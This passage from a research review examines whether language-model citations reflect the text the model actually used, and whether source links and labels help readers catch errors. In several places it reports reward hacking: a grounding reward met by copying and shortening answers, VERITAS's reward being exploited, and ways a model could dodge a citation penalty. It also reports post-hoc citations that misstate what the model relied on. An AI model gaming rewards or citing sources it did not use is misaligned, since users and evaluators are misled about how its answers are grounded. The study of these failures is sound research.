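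Abbas and colleagues also report that entailment classifiers could not tell whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages. They attribute this to the model choosing a passage that agrees with what it has written, which is reasonable for ordinary answers but doesn't fit their experiment. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage that contained the claimed number, so a good classifier should have rejected them. The result better supports the explanation that these classifiers miss wrong dates.

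In this test, the researchers changed the date in every passage that contained it, so a new answer shows that the model used its documents but not whether it used the one it cited.

When the model already knows a fact, a correct answer with a citation also doesn't show whether it used the cited passage or its memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number without any documents for 220 of the claims, and the original passages gave the same numbers. When the passages gave a false number instead, it followed them in 191 of those 220 cases.

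Suppose a model has learned in training that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, and it cites a guidebook that gives the same date. If someone removes the guidebook, the model still writes 1889, which suggests that it did not need the guidebook. If someone changes the guidebook's date to 1898, the model writes 1898, which suggests that it relies on the guidebook. Both results can hold for the same citation. The definition requires a causal effect but does not specify how to test for one, so a rate of unfaithful citation is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

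### Removing the cited evidence

Removal works better when the model doesn't already know the answer. In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) tested agents that explore a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and other entities joined by labelled links. They excluded five of 30 questions because the underlying model had answered them correctly without searching. On the other 25, the agents typically visited ten to twelve entities and cited about two.

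The researchers then removed the cited entities from the graph and ran each agent again. For comparison, they removed the same number of uncited ones at random, or kept only the cited ones. The table shows the share of correct answers:

| Agent | Full graph | Cited entities removed | Random entities removed | Only cited entities kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to cite anything | 76% | 36% | 84% | 68% |
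| Must submit its evidence before answering | 80% | 32% | 76% | 28% |
| Can cite only entities it has visited | 72% | 40% | 80% | 24% |

Removing cited entities did far more harm than removing random ones, so these citations usually pointed to something the agents needed. But the cited entities were often not enough on their own, especially for the two agents with stricter rules.

Part of that loss probably came from navigation, because an agent may pass through several entities to reach the one it cites and can get lost when they are removed. When the researchers kept the whole graph but hid the texts attached to uncited entities, accuracy was 72%, 60% and 64% for the three agents. With only 25 questions, each answer changes accuracy by four percentage points, so small differences are weak evidence.

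Terrenzi and colleagues conclude that a provenance record should include the route an agent took as well as the sources it cites. The three conditions for a faithful citation apply to one citation at a time, so an agent could meet all three with every citation and still leave out much of what shaped its answer.

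## Making the answer depend on the cited text

There are two main ways to address post-rationalization. A system can choose its evidence before it writes a sentence, so that the evidence may influence the sentence. Training can also reward a model when a sentence depends on the text it cites.

### Choosing the evidence first

GopherCite and GenProve write each citation after the statement it supports. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reverse that order:

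1. In content selection, the model copies out the spans of the source documents that it wants to use.
2. In sentence planning, it groups the spans into clusters, one for each sentence, and puts the clusters in order.
3. In the last step, it writes one sentence at a time, using the next cluster and the sentences it has already written. The cluster then serves as the sentence's citation.

To answer the visitor's question about the Eiffel Tower, the model would first pick out "opened in 1889" and "The east staircase closes for painting from 3 to 14 May". It would then plan a sentence for each quote before writing the answer.

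The researchers tested this with Gemini Pro on summaries of several news articles and on long answers to questions. Human raters compared it with a prompt that asks for citations to whole documents:

| Task | Method | Sentences fully supported | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Whole documents | 89.3% | 47 s |
| Summaries | Evidence first | 79.9% | 22 s |
| Answers | Whole documents | 87.6% | 59 s |
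| Answers | Evidence first | 94.4% | 35 s |

Checking was much faster with the new method, but it cited short spans, while the old method cited entire documents. The average sentence in the answers cited 48 tokens of text with the new method and 2,153 with the old one. A system that attached equally short spans after writing the answer might save as much time.

Slobodkin and colleagues tried adding citations after the text was written, using a version of RARR that searched the same documents for evidence. In the answers, an entailment classifier rated 50% of RARR's sentences as fully supported, against 89% when evidence was chosen first. The gap was only five percentage points in the summaries. The comparison is a little unfair to RARR because it also kept passages that contradicted the text. Choosing evidence first is slower, taking about 50 seconds per summary, compared with 9 for the ordinary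 prompt.

The method doesn't stop the model from using text other than the cited span. In the version the raters judged, Gemini planned and wrote the whole answer in a single call. The prompt included all the selected spans and the text around them, so any of this text could influence any sentence. Of the citations that raters found did not fully support their sentences, about 42% gave partial support. The missing details often came from the same source sentence or the one next to it.

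It also doesn't stop the model from using its weights. A model that already knows the tower's opening date can pick the guidebook's sentence because it contains 1889 and then write the date from memory, so the post-rationalization still happens, but at an earlier step.

A stricter version hid the surrounding text and had a much smaller fine-tuned model write each sentence from its own cluster, the sentences before it and, for answers, the question. The classifier classified only 64% of its summary sentences and 53% of its answer sentences as fully supported. Some of that shortfall may come from the classifier's trouble with sentence fragments, but hiding the other documents doesn't guarantee that a model will write only what the remaining text supports.

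### Rewarding dependence

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, measure dependence by taking text away. Let C be all the supplied text, E the cited sentences and r the statement that cites them. C∖E is the supplied text without the cited sentences. The first part of the reward is the probability drop, which measures how much less likely the statement becomes when the cited sentences disappear:

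drop = log P(r | C) − log P(r | C∖E)

The second part is the probability hold, which measures how well the statement's probability holds up when only the cited sentences remain:

hold = log P(r | E) − log P(r | C)

A large drop means that the model needed the cited text, and a hold near or above zero means that the cited text was enough. When the two are added, log P(r | C) cancels:

reward = drop + hold = log P(r | E) − log P(r | C∖E)

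Every probability also depends on the question and the answer so far, though the formulas don't show them. The model computes these probabilities itself, so the method needs no annotator or judge.

Take the statement "You cannot climb the east stairs on 10 May", and suppose the model gives it a probability of 0.20 with both documents available. (Real sentences have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) With natural logarithms, three possible citations might score as follows:

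| Cited text | P with cited text only | P with cited text removed | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, sentence 1 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 3.00 | 0.18 | 3.18 |
| Guidebook, sentence 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Notice, both sentences | 0.20 | 0.008 | 3.22 | 0.00 | 3.22 |

Citing the guidebook gets a clearly lower reward. But citing the whole notice gets a slightly higher reward than leaving out its unnecessary second sentence, "The lifts run as usual". That sentence hints that something else is not running as usual, so removing it makes the closed stairs a little harder to guess. Longer citations often have this advantage, because they leave fewer hints in the remaining text.

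Chuang and colleagues first use the reward to choose among citations. The model writes an answer and then samples ten citations for each statement, about five of them distinct on average. The software discards any that cite more than 384 tokens, unless the tokens come from a single sentence, and keeps the citation with the highest reward. In one published example, the chosen citation included the right three sentences and scored 0.578. The model's original citation omitted one of them, included a wrong one and scored 0.547.

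This selection takes extra time for every answer, so the researchers also train the model to cite better on the first attempt. Each training example is a pair of answers with identical statements, one with the original citations and the other with the selected ones. A method called SimPO makes the answer with the selected citations more probable relative to the other. When the original citations are shorter than the selected ones, the researchers add random nearby sentences to them so that the model doesn't just learn to cite more.

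They started from LongCite-8B, which already cites single sentences, and trained it on about 2,000 pairs. GPT-4o judged whether the citations supported the statements in five sets of long documents:

| Version | Citation F1 | Average citation length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| With selection | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| After training | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| After training, with selection | 79.1 | 94.7 |

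Longer citations do not explain all of the improvement. On HotpotQA, one of the five sets, always selecting the longest citation raised F1 from 64.1 to 65.1, while selecting by reward raised it to 68.8. Selecting by the drop or the hold alone gave about 67. Training could still make citations too long. When the researchers left out the random sentences, citations grew to 153 tokens and F1 on HotpotQA fell to 60.5.

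These scores measure correctness. Chuang and colleagues say that SelfCite teaches a model to cite the sources it uses, but they did not test this separately. Their results show that the text a model depends on is a good guide to the text that supports its statement.

However, a citation can get a high reward even if the cited text does not support the statement. Suppose the model misreads the notice and writes that the stairs are open on 10 May. If it makes the same mistake when given only the notice, and would not mention 10 May without it, the citation gets a high reward for a false statement.

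SelfCite also does little to make the answer depend on the documents. Both answers in a training pair contain the same statements, so training mainly moves the citations towards whatever text the statements already depend on. If a statement came from the model's weights, no citation will score well, but the selection step still picks the best candidate.

### Three hard cases

The reward has different problems with repeated facts, familiar facts and conclusions from several sources. The numbers here are again invented:

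| Case | Cited text | P with cited text only | P with cited text removed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two documents state the same fact | One copy | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| | Both copies | 0.20 | 0.01 | 3.00 |
| The model already knows the fact | The right passage | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| | An irrelevant passage | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| The statement adds two figures | Both figures | 0.50 | 0.001 | 6.21 |
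| | One figure | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |

Suppose the tourist office's website repeats the notice about the staircase. If the model cites only one copy, removing that copy doesn't change the answer, because the other is still there. The model can raise its reward by citing both, though a reader needs only one. The reward also can't show which copy the model used, since removing either one alone has no effect.

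With a familiar fact, such as the opening date of the Eiffel Tower, removing the guidebook barely matters because the model can supply 1889 itself. The right passage and an irrelevant one then get almost the same reward, so small differences in wording could determine which scores higher. A low reward also doesn't prove that a citation is bad. *Dr. Free* (2026), which uses a similar difference in likelihood to train search agents, points out that a small gain can mean either that the model already knew the answer or that the passage gave little help.

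The reward handles sums well. To conclude that 13,000 people visited the tower, the model needs both the 4,000 on the stairs and the 9,000 in the lifts. If it cites only the first figure, the drop is +6.21, because the sum is impossible without that figure, but the hold is −6.21, because that figure alone isn't enough. The two cancel, and only the complete citation scores well. The reward helps only if the model proposes the complete citation in the first place, which becomes less likely as the number of sources grows.

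Two other recent rewards also compare probabilities with and without evidence, but they score a search agent's steps rather than the citations in its answer. *IG-Search* (2026) rewards a search step when the documents it finds make the correct answer more likely than random documents do. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) hides the retrieved text and measures how much less likely the agent's next step becomes. This trains the agent to act on what it has found, which SelfCite does not do.

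*REFACT* (2026) rewards citations whose text is enough to answer the question. This is similar to checking that the answer stays likely when the model sees only the cited text, without checking that it becomes less likely when that text is removed. The test works even when a fact is repeated in the source, because a citation to either copy passes. But it can't show that the model needed the text it cited.

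### Penalising citations that follow planted words

Khan and Bhuyan suggest turning their planting probe into a training penalty, though they have not tried it. During reinforcement learning, the model would lose reward whenever its citation moved to the passage with the planted words. A program can check this by comparing strings, so training would not need a judge model.

The penalty would directly target a known fault, but a model could keep its citations from moving, and so avoid the penalty, without citing more faithfully. The probe always adds the words at the end of a passage, so the model might learn to give less weight to the ends of passages. Khan and Bhuyan recommend varying the position in future experiments. The model could also cite the first passage every time, or write from memory and then cite whichever passage best supports the text.

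Each check also needs a second answer from the model, which slows training. Khan and Bhuyan want to use the probe both to train models and to compare them afterwards. But once a model has trained against the probe, a good score is no longer strong evidence about its citations in general. Evaluating those would take a different test, such as changing the facts in the passages.

### Rewarding faithful reasoning

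Search agents usually write down their reasoning between searches, and this reasoning can also depart from the evidence. VERITAS, from *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), checks whether each search follows from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after it uses what the search found, and whether the final answer follows from the last reasoning step.

Existing agents already did well on the first link, so the researchers left it out of the reward:

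R = 1.0 × correct answer + 0.05 × use of evidence + 0.02 × support for the answer

A 14-billion-parameter model, trained to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgements, scores the use of evidence. For the last term, a program checks whether the answer appears in the preceding reasoning. The two smaller terms are added only after the first pass through the training data, and their weights increase gradually to their full values.

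Xu and colleagues trained Search-R1's base model with this reward. These are averages over seven sets of questions:

| Training | Correct answers | Use of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| With the evidence term | 44.7% | 69.7% |
| With the evidence term from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |

Delaying the evidence term gave more correct answers but less faithful reasoning. Xu and colleagues attribute the high score in the last row to the model exploiting the reward.

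The gain in correct answers is encouraging because it doesn't depend on the scoring model. The gain in the use of evidence is harder to interpret, since the same scoring model produced both the training reward and the test results. The scoring model also checks only whether the texts agree. An agent could find the guidebook, write "The guidebook gives 1889", answer "1889" from memory and still get full marks. VERITAS makes the reasoning easier to follow but doesn't test whether the answer depends on the evidence.

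### Testing with something other than the reward

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show that a rising reward can be misleading. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO to maximise the share of its sentences that a classifier judged supported. The score rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, mostly because the model copied more and wrote less. Copied text rose from 39% to 73% of each answer, and answers shrank from 74 words to 14. They also included fewer of the expected short answers, 27.6% compared with 45.5% before training.

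That reward measured support, but a reward for dependence could fail in similar ways. A model might fill its answers with odd details that nobody could guess without the documents, because the probability of such details drops sharply when the documents are removed. Faithfulness therefore needs a separate test.

Nobody seems to have trained a model to write answers that depend on the text they cite, and then measured the answers' faithfulness with a test clearly different from the one used in training. The closest work is on fact-checking. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether a set of sentences supports or refutes a claim, and to cite the sentences that settle it.

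REAL uses each claim twice. The model first sees all the sentences and learns to give the right verdict and the evidence for it. It then sees the same sentences with that evidence removed and learns to reply that there isn't enough information. Unlike SelfCite, REAL trains the model to change its answer when the evidence is missing.

Repeated facts would undermine this training, because the model would learn to abstain even when a second copy of the fact remained in the text. Deng and colleagues therefore had three other language models look for evidence that the original annotators had missed, and removed every sentence that a majority of the models marked.

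In the test, the researchers removed whatever sentences the model itself had cited and asked again. Immediate sensitivity is the share of its original accuracy that the model loses after this first removal, so 100% is ideal. The table compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER, which supplied the training claims, and on Climate-FEVER, which did not:

| Version | FEVER accuracy | FEVER sensitivity | Climate-FEVER accuracy | Climate-FEVER sensitivity |
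|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 83.1% | 43.8% | 69.4% | 37.1% |
| Trained without removals | 96.1% | 10.8% | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| REAL | 95.7% | 99.1% | 74.9% | 95.6% |

Ordinary training made the verdicts more accurate but much less dependent on the evidence. Llama learned to give a verdict every time, even when the evidence had been removed. REAL reversed this, and sensitivity also exceeded 92% on two other sets of claims about science and COVID-19.

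Deng and colleagues write that this dependence does not reduce accuracy. This holds relative to the untrained model, but leaving out the removals gave higher accuracy on all four sets, by ten points on Climate-FEVER. A model that stops filling gaps from memory can be expected to lose some accuracy. The loss is worthwhile if the user cares more about getting a verdict the documents can justify than about getting the most accurate one.

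The test is much like the training, since both remove evidence and treat abstaining as the correct response. Applying the test to new subjects shows that the behaviour generalises, but not that other tests of faithfulness would give the same result.

Deng and colleagues also compared each model's internal state just before the verdict with its state when it judged the claim from general knowledge, without any documents. As evidence disappeared, the original Llama's state moved closer to the general-knowledge state on three of the four sets, while the REAL version's state stayed roughly where it was.

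This is a different kind of test, but its result has a simpler explanation. The state just before the verdict probably reflects which verdict the model is about to give. The original model is still about to write "support" or "refute", as it would from memory, while the REAL version is about to abstain, so their states would differ for that reason alone. Activation patching, which van Dort and Heuss used to find what triggers a citation, would be more informative because it changes the internal state and measures the effect on the output.

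Researchers could also test SelfCite with a simple behavioural experiment. They would give LongCite-8B, before and after SelfCite's training, two documents that state the same invented fact, and keep the questions where it cites only one of them. They would then change the fact in the cited document on one run and in the other document on the next. If the answer changes to match the edit more often when the edit is in the cited document, the citation contains information about which document the model used. SelfCite's training should widen that gap.

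## Whether source links and labels help people check answers

A correct and faithful citation doesn't help readers who never open it, or who open it and still miss an error in the answer. Advocates of fine-grained provenance expect it to make checking faster and better. User studies have measured how long people take, how many errors they catch and how much they trust the answer. A link can improve one of these without improving the others.

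### Finding the right passage

The most encouraging results come from *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024). They had GPT-4 summarise medical notes and then link phrases in each summary to passages in the original note. Hovering over a phrase highlights the matching passage in the note beside it. GPT-4 added these links after writing the summary, so they don't necessarily show what it used.

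Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about the notes, half of them with links and half without. Four of the eight questions came with summaries that contained real hallucinations, and people could answer correctly only by noticing where the summary and the note disagreed. With links, they got 70% of these right, compared with 12.5% without, and took 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9. When experts had corrected the summaries and links beforehand, people were again faster with links. They were also right more often (90% against 75%), but that difference could be due to chance.

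The links worked so well because a false phrase was usually linked to the passage it misstated. Similarly, a link from "The east stairs are open on 10 May" to the management's notice would expose the error at once. But the test also favoured links, because the notes were only about 300 words long and each question directed people to the disputed point, which doesn't happen in ordinary reading. People were about equally confident with and without links, even though those without links were mostly wrong.

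Better evidence can help readers correct claims without saving them time. In *Attribution Gradients* (2025), readers could expand a citation to see an excerpt, then the sources that the excerpt cited. They wrote substantially better corrections of AI-generated claims than people who used a chat tool for papers, with about the same effort.

### Counter-evidence that links leave out

A link to supporting text doesn't help when the contrary evidence is somewhere else. *eTracer* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered study. Thirty people read 15 answers beside their source documents and decided whether to cite each of 35 sentences as written. The documents supported all the sentences but also contradicted 20 of them. Human annotators supplied the highlighted evidence, so model errors did not affect the results.

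| Display | Time per answer | Right decisions, supported only | Right decisions, also contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without links | 114 s | 73.0% | 27.9% |
| Links to supporting sentences | 91 s | 77.6% | 23.4% |
| Links to supporting and contradicting sentences | 117 s | 85.8% | 51.9% |

Links to supporting sentences cut the time people took by about a fifth but did not help them find conflicts. The share of right decisions about contradicted sentences fell from 27.9% to 23.4%, which could easily be chance, so the study doesn't show that such links make conflicts harder to find. Adding the contradicting sentences, in red, more than doubled the share of right decisions, but people then took as long as they did without links.

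The scoring counted participants as wrong if they noticed a conflict but judged the supporting source to be better, so more people may have noticed the conflicts than were scored as correct. Most of the contradictions in the test collection were also artificial, written by annotators and added as extra documents.

GenProve's triples correspond to the second row of the table, since they can only present a source as support. In this study, people accepted about three-quarters of the contradicted sentences, even though their whole task was inspection and the full documents were on the screen. That weakens the case for treating the tags as an aid to inspection and leaving readers responsible for looking further, as Wei and colleagues recommend.

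Searching for contradictions and showing them is a more promising remedy, though real systems will miss some. Chu and colleagues' model identified 18 of the 24 naturally occurring contradictions in their test set.

### Trust without checking

People's opinion of an answer is a poor guide to how accurate its citations are. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people rate four search engines that write cited answers. Citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations were accurate. Answers that seemed more useful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers suspect that systems that copy closely from web pages cite them accurately but write less helpful answers.

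*Search Arena* (2025) collected people's preferences between AI systems that search the web. People favoured answers with more citations, but this doesn't show that they read the citations.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recorded both how much people trusted a chatbot's answers and whether they checked them. Each of the 303 participants asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, answers had zero, one or five citations. Some groups' citations were to relevant web pages, while others' were to pages picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

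People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. The paper's abstract says that even random citations raised trust, but the main text directly compares answers without citations only to answers whose random citations people checked. Trust averaged 7.55 for the checked answers and 7.73 for answers without citations, so random citations did not raise trust among people who looked at them.

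People checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and checking meant only hovering over a citation number to see a web address. Those who checked gave lower ratings, perhaps because doubt had led them to check.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) supports the finding on trust. In a preregistered experiment with a nationally representative US sample, links and citations increased trust in AI search even when they were incorrect or invented.

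Showing sources does not always raise trust, however. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer, sometimes with icons for its sources. The icons did not significantly raise trust or perceived accuracy compared with no indicator. Icons in a screenshot may be less persuasive than working links. People were also bad at spotting wrong answers, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. On average, they rated the accuracy of wrong answers at 3.63 out of 5 and right answers at 3.78.

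A source link can raise trust without helping people catch errors. Suppose 100 people read a false sentence that links to a passage refuting it. If ten open the link and seven of them notice the error, the other 93 people still believe the sentence, and many of them may trust it more because it has a link. If the link also keeps eight people from looking the fact up elsewhere and finding the error, fewer people catch it than would have without the link.

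How often people open evidence depends heavily on where it is. According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), only 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies clicked links to external sources. In its own fact-checking experiment, where the evidence was part of the task screen, about two-thirds of participants opened every document. But they had been given claims to judge, which is a stronger reason to look than ordinary curiosity.

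Links can also help people judge answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that clickable sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. Explanations made them rely more on both.

### What relation labels could add

No published study seems to have tested whether readers check answers better when they see the labels "quotation", "compression" and "inference", so the argument for labels has to rest on indirect evidence.

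The best argument for labels is that they could help people decide what to check first. Worledge and colleagues found that in answers built from quotes, 3 of 1,383 citations failed to support any part of their sentence. In answers that condensed sources or drew conclusions from them, 23 of 998 failed, about ten times the rate. A reader with little time therefore has reason to skip checking the quotations.

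The benefit depends on the labels being right. Suppose a report has ten quotations, of which 2% are wrong, and ten inferences, of which 20% are wrong. A reader has time to check five sentences and notices every error in them:

| How the reader chooses five sentences | Expected errors caught |
|---|---|
| At random | 5 × 0.11 = 0.55 |
| Labelled "inference", all labels right | 5 × 0.20 = 1.00 |
| Labelled "inference", 70% of labels right | 5 × (0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.02) = 0.73 |

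If only half the labels are right, the advantage over choosing at random disappears.

Mislabelling can also do harm. Suppose the management's notice reads "The east staircase closes for painting from 3 to 14 May" and the model writes "The east staircase reopens on 14 May". This inference is doubtful because the closure may include 14 May. The correct label, "inference", gives the reader a reason to open the notice and check whether the conclusion follows, and the problem with the date is then easy to see.

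If the label is "quotation", the reader may assume that the management announced the reopening date and skip the link. Anyone who opens it will see that the notice doesn't contain the word "reopens". The wrong label therefore does most harm to readers who use labels to decide which links to skip, and helping them decide is the main reason for having labels. If "quotation" means copied text, software could compare the wording with the source and reject the wrong label. There is no equally simple test for the other two labels.

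Even a correct label can give false reassurance. In one of Worledge and colleagues' examples, a system answered a question about property rights in India with an exact quote from a website. The quote was one of the options in a multiple-choice question that asked which statements were correct. A reader who only checked that the wording matched could miss that the statement might be false.

Readers may also give a label more meaning than it has. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence ratings, one took "very confident" to mean that the system had already checked the answer. People could likewise take the label "quotation" to mean "verified".

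People might also rely on labels instead of using them to guide their checking. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes the fact-checking experiment, reports that people used the evidence less often when they also had a written explanation, though they still turned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. A one-word label gives them much less to find fault with, so it might prompt less checking than an explanation does.

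Showing the reasoning may work better than naming its type. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) built a display for statements about website traffic. For the claim that 31.3% of users abandoned their shopping carts, it shows the users the system selected and the subtraction it performed (67.3% − 36% = 31.3%). The same display would show a reader that the total of 13,000 Eiffel Tower visitors is a sum.

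In one of their experiments, 90 people rated ten statements, four of them wrong, on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate). People who saw the steps rated the wrong statements −2.17 on average, compared with 0.03 for those who saw program code and 1.63 for those who saw no explanation. But the display of steps also marked the errors in red and was always open. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to errors already marked for them, but not whether they would have found the errors from the steps alone.

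*HoT* (2025) describes a method in which a model highlights the facts its answer relies on, and raises the concern that the highlights may lead people to accept wrong answers. As a possible remedy, a second model rated its confidence in each highlight. It gave low confidence to 13.8% of highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% in right ones. But it gave high confidence to 73.0% of highlights in wrong answers, so marking only the doubtful ones would leave most of these unmarked.

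### A study with planted errors

To find out whether labels help, researchers could give people the same answers in four versions: without links, with plain links, with links and correct labels, and with links and labels that are wrong as often as a real model's. Every linked version would cite the same sentences, so any difference in results between plain and labelled links would come from the labels.

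The researchers would plant several kinds of error:

- an inference that doesn't follow from its source
- a summary that drops an important condition
- an exact quote taken out of context
- a link to the wrong sentence
- a claim that another document contradicts

In the version with imperfect labels, some of the bad inferences would have the label "quotation". Most sentences should be correct, because people who expect errors everywhere will check more than usual. Participants should also be free to ignore the links, and should have a task that requires using the answer, such as planning a visit.

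The researchers would record the time participants spent, the links they opened, the errors they caught and the correct sentences they rejected. Rejections of correct sentences matter because the word "inference" might make readers suspicious of sound conclusions. Participants would also rate their trust in each sentence. The researchers would report these ratings separately for true and false sentences, because a rise in both would mean only that the answers had become more persuasive.

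Comparing labels with plain links would take more people than most of the earlier experiments had. Suppose people catch 50% of the errors with plain links and 60% with labels. Detecting that difference takes about 390 independent judgements per version, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. If each person judges six errors, and judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, each version needs twice as many judgements, about 780, which means 130 people.

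Comparing plain links with imperfect labels would be most informative, because readers will get imperfect labels in practice. If labels help only when they are all correct, the model's labelling has to improve before the labels are useful. If people catch more bad inferences overall but miss more of those mislabelled "quotation", designers could keep the "inference" label as a prompt to check and show "quotation" only when software has confirmed the wording.
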